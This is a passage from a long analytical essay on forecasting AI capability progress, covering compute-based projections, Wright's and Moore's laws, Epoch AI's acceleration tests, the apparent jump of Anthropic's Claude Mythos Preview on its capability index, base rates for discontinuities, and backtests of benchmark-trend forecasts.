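None of this tests r, because algorithms stay the same within each family. OpenAI's record can't test it either, since its compute growth had not yet slowed. Suppose instead that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of the recent pace, regardless of compute. Slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would then slow the growth of the horizon by about a quarter, and a 6-month doubling time would become 8 months rather than 12. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model and OpenAI's staff continued to grow, halving the growth rate of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The long delays therefore remain when human researchers are included, but they depend on the assumption that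 experiments are the main constraint on new algorithms.

The slowdown is plausible, but its timing is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the world's stock only while they use a small share of it. If their combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it will reach about 80% within five years. Fourfold growth would then require annual spending on chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion, to more than double every year.

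Training compute has also grown because training runs have become longer, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach nine months around 2027. It argues that beyond that length, a developer would do better to start later with newer hardware and methods. If nothing replaced this contribution, annual growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. That is a much smaller change than the fall to twofold in the example, so a slowdown in compute growth does not necessarily mean that horizons will take twice as long to double.

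These forecasts can't be scored yet, unlike some earlier slowdown forecasts, and may be hard to score even in 2029. Nguyen and Fithian note that the human task times behind METR's measure go up to 30 hours and that extending them looks hard. METR's tasks are also all self-contained, but most work that takes people months involves collaboration, so it is not obvious what a one-month horizon would mean in practice.

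### Progress that does not follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research enough to make up for slower compute growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines an extreme version of this possibility, in which compute and the number of human researchers stop growing and progress accelerates anyway. For this to happen, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the supply of automated research labour and the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli estimates that a doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings of the labour supply and 3.45 of the ceiling, with wide margins of error, and progress accelerates in 49% of simulations.

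The result depends mostly on how quickly AI becomes more efficient at research it can already do, and published estimates of that pace differ by a factor of ten. Progress never accelerates by itself in the fifth of simulations where the pace is slowest, but it does in 85% of the fifth where it is fastest. The 49% figure should not be read as the chance that Whitfill and colleagues are wrong. Tadepalli counts the compute that runs the automated researchers but not the compute they would need for experiments. If experiments are the constraint, extra AI researchers will have to wait for the same chips. But AI research assistance could also shorten the projected delays considerably without causing a runaway acceleration.

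AI progress has already sped up without a matching change in the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Yet the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A forecaster would have missed this change either by extending the older benchmark trend or by multiplying training compute by a fixed slope. Agreement between the two methods would not have been evidence that they were right, because both assume that the old relationship will continue.

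Whitfill and colleagues assume that horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. METR's later revision found faster growth since 2023, which weakens that assumption. The 95% interval for the doubling time since then is 107 to 161 days, and even 161 days is shorter than the average for the whole period. Research done by AI may since have added to the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the acceleration in Anthropic's scores but has no decisive evidence. Compute is therefore a poor proxy for all the inputs when developers are changing how they train models or whether people or AI do the research.

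### Moore's law and Wright's law

Economists who study the cost of technology have the same problem, and they have many more series to work with. In its general form, Moore's law holds that cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, holds that cost falls as a power of cumulative production, x:

Moore's law: cost = Be^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = Bx^(−w)

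When cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, Moore's law and Wright's law give the same costs, provided w = m/g. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and cost falls 10% a year, both laws fit perfectly. If cumulative production then starts doubling every 18 months, Moore's law still predicts a 10% annual fall in cost, while Wright's law predicts 19%.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using series of 10 to 39 years. It repeatedly fitted each law to the early part of a series and forecast the costs that followed. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every series, and the measured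 Wright exponent w matched m/g, the rate of cost decline divided by the rate of production growth. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which law would hold if production growth changed.

Wright's law was also tested with information that a real forecaster would lack. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out that tests of Wright's law use actual future production, whereas tests of Moore's law use only past costs. Even with this advantage, Wright's law made errors that were highly correlated with those of Moore's law. A forecaster who relies on compute likewise has to forecast compute first, so any error in OpenAI's spending plan carries over to Whitfill and colleagues' date of 2033.

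*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses a better test: American military production in the Second World War, which rose and fell with the needs of the battlefield and not with the price of weapons. Ford, for example, began making one model of armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut output sharply by the following spring. Because production did not follow a smooth exponential, the researchers could estimate how much of the fall in costs was associated with cumulative production and how much occurred over time regardless of production.

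| Data | Share of the cost decline that came with time alone |
|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 54% |

So both laws were about half right. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. The split is rough because time and cumulative production were still fairly correlated and products varied a lot. In the contract data, the effect of production disappeared when Lafond and colleagues gave each branch its own time trend. They also had no monthly figures for research spending, which may have lowered costs too.

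If AI progress divided in the same way, with half following compute and half continuing regardless, a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold would lengthen a 6-month doubling time to 8 months. This happens to match the earlier figure for algorithms that keep improving at their recent pace. Building tanks is a weak analogy for training AI models, but the wartime data show that a model based on inputs can include a real cause of progress and still overestimate the effect of slower growth in that input.

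### Tasks with no trend to extend

When every model fails a task, benchmark results give a forecaster almost nothing to work with. Imagine a benchmark whose difficulty is 40 ECI points above the best current model and whose slope is 0.2. If the best models keep gaining 14 points a year, the formula for the index gives these scores:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points below the benchmark's difficulty | 40 | 26 | 12 | −2 |
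| Expected score | 0.03% | 0.5% | 8% | 60% |

A straight line through the first two scores would take more than a century to reach 60%. The S-curve would give the right answer only if the forecaster already knew the benchmark's difficulty, which nobody can estimate while every model scores about zero.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters should reason from the resources a task requires when AI can't yet do it competently, but accepts that trends are often more reliable for tasks AI can already do with some competence. Erdil warns against assuming that future systems will just be better versions of present ones. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well where a programmer could specify the rules, but deep learning soon overturned that expectation. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's important abilities included neither programming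 nor mathematics. More recently, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years, starting from the fifth of American work, measured by wages, that language models could affect. Erdil objects that this estimate leaves out everything AI will learn to do in the meantime.

As a starting point, Erdil uses the human brain, which shows that certain resources are enough for any mental task a person can do:

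- about 10^15 operations per second while working
- about 10^24 operations of training, which is what a brain performs in its first 30 years
- as much training data as a person encounters in a lifetime
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, the rough size of the genome, which evolution found with far fewer than 10^45 operations

Erdil argues that for most tasks, developers already have the first three and lack only the algorithm. To estimate when they might find it, he assumes that each tenfold increase in the total computation used, up to the limit of 10^45 operations, is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. He estimates the total so far at between 10^26 and 10^30 operations and expects it to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10^30, that growth covers 3 of the 15 remaining tenfold increases, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves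 this to 10% to account for doubts about the model, then argues that the real figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training and inference compute.

The thousandfold increase looks reasonable so far. From March 2025 to the end of 2030, growth of threefold a year would multiply compute by almost 600 and growth of fourfold by about 3,000. The other numbers are much less secure. The limit of 10^45 comes from physics and is far above what evolution probably needed, and the answer changes a lot with a lower one:

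| Computation spent so far | Limit of 10^45 | Limit of 10^40 | Limit of 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 16% | 21% | 33% |
| 10^30 operations | 20% | 30% | 60% |

The argument gives no reason to prefer any one of these columns. Giving every tenfold step the same chance expresses ignorance, and it treats directed research like evolution's blind search. Sarma and colleagues criticise all forecasts based on the brain's computing power because they rest on the undemonstrated assumption that matching that power leads to general intelligence. Erdil avoids the simplest form of this mistake by making the algorithm a separate requirement, but he has little evidence about how hard that algorithm is to find. His argument shows that a zero score today does not rule out success within a few years, but it is a weak basis for estimating probabilities.

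It does better at predicting which tasks AI will master first. Erdil expects AI to reach human level earliest where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people an especially efficient algorithm. Scientific reasoning should therefore come before perception and movement, even though people find science harder. The pattern in early 2026 fits this prediction. METR's note reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

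The data requirement may be harder to meet than Erdil suggests, since a person's lifetime of data includes feedback on what worked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that developers struggle to apply reinforcement learning to tasks where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. In one of METR's new tests, AI models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. People can do this work, so the brain's resources are enough for it, but we can't predict from that, or from a run of zero scores, when AI will be able to do it.

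## What counts as a jump, and how often do jumps happen?

Whether a jump has happened depends on how the forecaster measures results and which earlier results define the trend. Suppose that in one year the best score on one benchmark rises from 2% to 4%, while the best score on another rises from 10% to 12%.

| Measure of the gain | 2% to 4% | 10% to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2 | 2 |
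| Ratio of new score to old | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Fall in the failure rate | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The ECI formula sets them equal to α(C − D), so they rise linearly with capability. If the two benchmarks have the same slope, the first gain reflects 3.5 times as much progress as the second. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the gains correspond to 3.4 and 1.0 ECI points.

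The choice of scale can change which benchmark is forecast to reach 50% first. If both benchmarks keep gaining two percentage points a year, the first will reach 50% in 23 years and the second in 19. If both keep gaining log-odds at the same yearly rate as before, the first will reach it in four and a half years and the second in almost ten.

Log-odds are usually the better choice for forecasting because scores tend to follow an S-curve, but log-odds magnify noise when scores are near zero. On a test with 100 questions, going from 2% to 4% means two more right answers. If the two models' results are treated as independent samples, the test would need about 600 questions for that gain to exceed two standard errors.

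The earlier results matter just as much. A score of 4% is on trend if the previous three years' best scores were 0.5%, 1% and 2%, but it is a jump if they were all 2%.

### Does capability have a scale?

Log-odds measure success on benchmark questions, and nobody knows exactly how that success relates to capability. A more radical objection is therefore that we can't say how large a gain in capability is, or whether the gains are growing.

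Benchmarks can still rank models. If one model beats another on a wide range of tests, it is probably more capable. But a ranking doesn't show how fast progress is. If four yearly models score 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which keeps the order but makes progress seem to accelerate, while taking square roots makes it seem to slow down. A forecaster who reports an acceleration is assuming that one of these scales is correct.

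Measuring capability in hours, as METR's time horizon does, gives strange results even though hours have a true zero and equal units. The horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months later. In hours, that increase was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but on a logarithmic scale it was slightly more than one doubling. Human psychology may also explain some of the exponential growth. If a slightly harder task takes people several times as long, a steady rise in ability will look like exponential growth in hours.

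The ECI has a different weakness, because it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-curve, apart from its position and steepness. Another curve might fit about as well but stretch the scale differently. The benchmarks also change along with the models. Many tests published since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. If the newer tests separate models more sharply than the older ones, the index could bend upward even if models were improving steadily. METR's tasks could produce a similar bend where very short tasks give way to longer ones. Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, but a shared distortion could account for some of that agreement.

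One reply is that a forecaster doesn't need the true scale, only one that has predicted well and was fixed before the new results came in. Another is to measure jumps in time. If a model reaches a level in June that the trend reaches in December, it is six months early on any scale, because stretching the scale moves the model and the trend together. This works well for comparing a follower with the leader, but less well for a record-breaking model, because the forecaster must extend the trend past the existing data, and the shape of the extension depends on the scale.

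A third reply is to measure something with a natural unit, such as money. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This apparent acceleration may reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Suppose two companies have revenues of 9 and 1 and grow at constant rates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

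The objection is therefore strongest against statements such as "progress has doubled in speed" and much weaker against the claim that a particular model arrived earlier than expected from its predecessors.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The most systematic search for a change of pace is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. The researchers used four metrics:

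- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of their own that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2

They fitted eight curves to each metric, where t is the time in years since the first result.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A change in level and in pace |
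| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break placed by the data | Constant pace, or one change |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Capability becomes infinite at t₀ |

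A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors in predicting later models. They then added the later results one at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors each time. This method, called expanding-window validation, resembles how a forecaster updates after each release. The researchers decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the data used in each fit.

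They also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a new record, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, and one of these filled the gaps between releases with straight lines so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The researchers then removed single results or blocks of results to see whether a different curve would fit best, and the main conclusions held up.

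Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the curve that fit those three best overall had separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models, so the change was both a one-off rise and a steeper slope. The "reasoning" label is only approximate, because developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning over the same few months.

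A single straight line made the best predictions on WeirdML. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. But the series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The three accelerations are not independent, because the same companies' models appear in all three series and the metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The researchers also chose their eight curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had arrived, whereas a forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to include the winning curve.

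Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test doesn't establish how fast future progress will be. Suppose, for example, that an index gains 36 points in three years. In one version, it gains 6 points a year for 18 months, rises by 6 points at once and then gains 14 points a year. In the other, its pace rises steadily from 6 points a year to 18. If both trends continue, the two versions will be only 2.5 points apart six months later, but 16 points apart after two years.

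### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In the model's system card, the test report a developer publishes alongside a model, Anthropic used the AECI to check whether the company's progress had sped up. It included only models that had advanced its own frontier, fitted one straight line to those before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic tried each of the three previous frontier models as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios.

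| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

The ratios differ this much because both depend on one new model. Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, according to a passage from its Opus 4.7 system card quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. That puts the model about five months ahead of the trend. If the 5.8 points were a one-off rise and the pace never changed, the rise would add about 35 points a year to the slope measured from Opus 4.6, two months before, for a ratio of about 3.6. Measured from Opus 4.5, four and a half months before, it would add 16 points a year, for a ratio of 2.2. A single rise in level can therefore produce much the same spread of ratios as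 Anthropic reported, so a ratio above 1 does not show that the pace had changed.

The size of the rise is also uncertain. When Anthropic recalculated the index in June, Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The interval is wider than the rise, but its lower end is still about 3 points above the old trend. Anthropic computed the intervals by refitting the index to random subsets of its benchmarks, so the intervals don't include uncertainty from the initial choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic calls the greatest uncertainty. Few of those benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

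Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.7 ranged from moderate to very large on individual tests. In one cybersecurity test that Anthropic reported in May, a model tries to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 1.2% of trials and Mythos Preview in 70.8%, a gain of 5.3 in log-odds. In another, CyberGym, a model tries to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a short description. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, a gain of 0.6 in log-odds. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in developing working attacks.

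The time horizon gives a result between these extremes. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview, compared with 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is 1.4 doublings in roughly two months, which would have taken four to six months at the pace since 2024.

### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation is chance, combined with the choice of comparison. Todd notes that one model should barely change the best estimate of a trend and that Anthropic may have been catching up after falling behind on the ECI. An outside estimate that converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale put Mythos Preview close to the industry-wide trend. Todd treats this as a difference between two indexes, but a reader pointed out that both charts use the same data from Anthropic. The charts differ in the earlier trend used for comparison. Mythos Preview was well ahead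 of Anthropic's previous models but roughly where one would have expected the industry's best model to be.

Timing adds more uncertainty. A gain of 8 points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year, but the rate is only 32 if Anthropic needed another month to finish the model.

The second explanation is a larger training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, and Todd takes this as a sign that it was about five times larger. The slope that Ho and colleagues measured in Llama models implies that five times the training compute adds about 7 ECI points. The comparison is rough, because price is a poor guide to compute and the AECI is a different index, but size alone could account for a rise of 5.8 points. However, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that the training run used about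 10^27 operations. That would have been normal for the industry, though it could still have been unusually large for Anthropic.

Anthropic gives human research as a third explanation. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and the hardest to support in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

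The remaining explanation is that AI had started to speed up AI research, which would matter most for forecasting because the gains could compound. Staff who answered a survey estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. That is probably too high, as METR suspects, and Todd reports that Greenblatt's estimate is about 1.6 times. Mythos Preview also could not have helped much with its own development, so the relevant figure is the gain from earlier models. In February, Anthropic's researchers had given a median estimate of 2 times and a mean of 2.5 times for Opus 4.6.

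More productive researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor, because they still need compute to test their ideas. Suppose the pace of progress, P, rises as a power of researchers' productivity, U:

P = U^k

Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by 1.75 times, which makes k about 0.4. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold gain, roughly ten times what its staff reported, which makes k about 0.19. Explaining even the lowest slope ratio, 1.86, would require productivity to rise almost fivefold with Greenblatt's k and about 26-fold with Anthropic's. Staff reported nothing close to that for Opus 4.6, so AI-assisted research probably explains only a small part of the rise.

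Todd also considers whether models may have been acquiring general skills in planning and correcting errors, which would make progress on long tasks keep accelerating. He finds chance and a larger training run the most plausible explanations but does not rule out the others.

### What the next models showed

The explanations lead to different predictions. If Mythos Preview was a fluke, later models should return to the old trend. If its jump came from a single advance or a larger training run, they should stay above the trend by about the same margin. If gains in AI research or general skills were producing further gains, the margin should keep growing.

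Anthropic published AECI scores for four later models between May and September. It refits the whole index each time, so only scores from the same system card are comparable. Mythos 5, for example, scored 161.3 in June and 159.5 in September.

| System card | New model | AECI | Comparison in the same card |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | Opus 4.7 at 154.1, Mythos Preview at 158.3 |
| June | Mythos 5 | 161.3 | Mythos Preview at 158.9 |
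| July | Opus 5 | 162.1 | Mythos 5 at 161.3 |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | Mythos 5 at 159.5, Opus 5 at 160.7 |

The first evidence came from Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the old trend. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its size. Opus 4.8 also stayed on the old trend.

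Mythos 5 was a better test of whether the new pace would last. It scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview after about two months. That is a rate of 14 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. Anthropic concluded that the trend had shifted upward and then continued at the same slope, and that the result was inconsistent with compounding gains. METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

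Opus 5 then became the first Opus-class model to score above the old trend, matching Mythos 5 within the margin of error. If size alone had caused the Mythos rise, one would not expect a model from another class to match Mythos 5 a month later, unless Anthropic had used the larger models to train Opus 5 or had changed the size of its Opus models. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but said the evidence was not conclusive.

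By September, Anthropic was more confident and described the Mythos Preview rise as a one-time event that had shifted the whole trend line. Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points more than Mythos 5 had three months earlier. The two gains since April total 4.9 points in five months. The old pace of 13.6 points a year would have produced 5.7 points in that time, and double that pace 11.3.

These scores therefore favour a rise in level, but not conclusively. The interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.2 to 169.0, and Anthropic said in the same document that it was seeing early signs of potential acceleration in its research and that its indicators would be slow to reflect a recent change. METR's later assessment found a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025, which is evidence against that interpretation.

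In April, the two readings had very different implications. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that if the time horizon doubled every month from an estimated 87 hours, by the end of 2026 models would be able to complete tasks that take a person more than five years. The article called this scenario unlikely and the rise probably an outlier, and the next five months of AECI scores supported that judgement.

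### How often jumps happen

The best-known attempt to count jumps is *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They looked at nearly 40 past trends in technology, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. They measured each jump by how many years the same advance would have taken at the previous rate, and included only jumps worth at least ten years of progress.

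The researchers found ten events that were worth more than 100 years of progress and clearly visible in the data, plus 53 smaller or less certain ones. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large jumps, and slightly more than half contained a jump of any kind. But the researchers had picked many of the trends because they suspected a jump, so they treat these shares as upper limits for an ordinary trend.

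Whether nuclear weapons count as a jump also depends on the measure. They were worth thousands of years of earlier progress in explosive power per kilogram, but they did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar.

Almost nothing in the AI record would qualify as a jump by this standard. Mythos Preview was about five months early. The shift to reasoning models was larger, but by April 2026 the faster pace since September 2024 had put the ECI only about two years ahead of the old trend, not counting the initial rise. At the old pace of 6 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 60 ECI points, three times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress sets a high bar in a field that moves this fast, and a change worth only two years can still make a forecast badly wrong.

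Smaller thresholds give much higher rates, as the table shows.

| What counts as a jump | Record | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 years of progress at once | AI Impacts' trends, per year | About 0.1% |
| The same | AI Impacts' trends, per new data point | About 1.4% |
| A faster pace, counted by metric | Epoch AI's four metrics, 2023 to April 2026 | 3 of 4 |
| A faster pace, counted by cause | The same | 1 in just over three years |
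| A rise worth about five months | Anthropic's frontier models, March 2024 to September 2026 | 1 in two and a half years |
| A lasting change of pace | The same, as Anthropic interprets it | None |

The first two rows describe the same jumps. Many of AI Impacts' trends go for years without a new record, whereas leading AI models set records several times a year. If a field sets ten records a year and 1.4% of them are large jumps, the chance of at least one in a year is about 13%, not 0.1%. The historical data don't show whether the chance of a jump depends on the number of years or the number of attempts.

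Counting Epoch AI's three breaks by metric would also mislead, because all three came with the arrival of reasoning models. Dividing them by the roughly 13 years that the four series cover together gives 23% a year for each metric, but this treats them as separate events. Some apparent breaks may also be false alarms. The method used by Ho and colleagues wrongly reported a break 38% of the time in simulations, and at that rate four steady series would produce one or two breaks on average. Epoch AI's validation on later data offers some protection against false alarms, but nobody has published its method's false-alarm rate.

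Counting by cause leaves one event in a little over three years, or about 30% a year. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If such changes happen at random, this record is compatible with anything from less than one a century to about 1.7 a year. For the coming year, the AI record supports a base rate in the tens of per cent for a rise worth a few months of progress at a single company. The AI Impacts data suggest a far lower rate for a jump worth decades of progress.

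## How well has extending benchmark trends worked?

If the pace of progress changes only once every few years, extending the current trend should work most of the time. One can test this by taking the results available on a past date, extending them by a fixed rule and comparing the forecasts with later models' scores.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of forecasting back to 2020, when Lukas Finnveden used GPT-3's results to predict how larger models would do on several language tests. In 2024, David Owen found that training compute predicted the average score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks. Similarly, when Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's time horizons, their combined index of benchmarks explained 85% of the variation, compared with 62% for the median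 single benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real problems in open-source software, gave worse predictions than assigning every model the average horizon.

### From release date to benchmark score

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting a benchmark score. Two of them predict the score directly, from either a model's release date or its training compute. The other four first predict the model's general ability and then convert that into a score:

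ability = a + b × (release date or logarithm of compute)

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + d × ability)))

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of ability. One was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other was the first principal component of its benchmark scores, the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. They fitted the straight line only to models that led the field when they came out, and the S-curve to all models.

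As an invented example, suppose the best rating rises by 100 points a year, and 100 points add 1.5 to the log-odds of success on some benchmark. If the best model scores 60% today, the forecast for next year is 87%.

For the backtest, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and predicted each group from all the earlier ones (expanding-window validation). The table gives the typical error for leading models across six benchmarks, in percentage points.

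| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods started from the release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, whereas their compute figures covered only pre-training. The result is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead, because some of the test periods lasted only two months.

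They then used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings, which were public for nearly all leading models, to forecast scores on three benchmarks for January 2026. They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, which assumed different levels of elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance. The low forecast of 54% assumed a simple agent with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high forecast of 87% was for the best agent anyone had built.

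The best score at the start of 2026 was 80.9%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The high forecast was six points too high, which is less than the typical error in the backtest. Assuming no progress would have been much less accurate, since the best public agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 62% when Pimpale and colleagues wrote. They expected the best score to reach 90% around March 2026, which implies that their curve passed 80.9% three or four months before January. The curve had been close in August 2025, when it implied a score between 75% and 80% and a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the record at 75%.

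Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low, because their method left out the gains from reasoning models. One possible reason it was too high instead is that their S-curve rises to 100%, although faulty questions can make a perfect score impossible. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. With the same ceiling on SWE-bench Verified and no other change to the curve, the forecast would have been 81% instead of 87%. This only illustrates the possible size of the effect, since a curve refitted with a lower ceiling would also have a different shape.

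The 54% forecast assumed a weak scaffold, so it isn't comparable with a record score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems with that scaffold, only about half of what it solved with the best one. Forecasting a published score therefore required predicting how much work developers would put into elicitation as well as how good their models would be.

The other two benchmarks are weaker tests of the method. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high. Few people had tried to get the best possible scores from models on Cybench, so even the high forecast extended results that were probably well below what the models could do. Later scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each exercise.

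On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research engineering, the forecast was 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert. METR's time horizon offers an indirect check, because METR counts the RE-Bench tasks as eight-hour tasks and requires a model to match people who worked on them for about that long. Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours suggests that it would usually have fallen short, which is consistent with a score below 1. But the check is weak because METR's margin of error includes eight hours. The forecast's 95% interval for when models would reach expert level was also very wide, from August 2025 to May 2033.

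### METR's doubling time

METR's seven-month doubling time has had a harder test, because the pace changed while forecasters were using it. A later version of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives an estimate of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers also tested the trend backwards by fitting it to models released since 2023, leaving out the shortest tasks. The result agreed with the earlier trend, although it was about 20% faster. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was already further above the long trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

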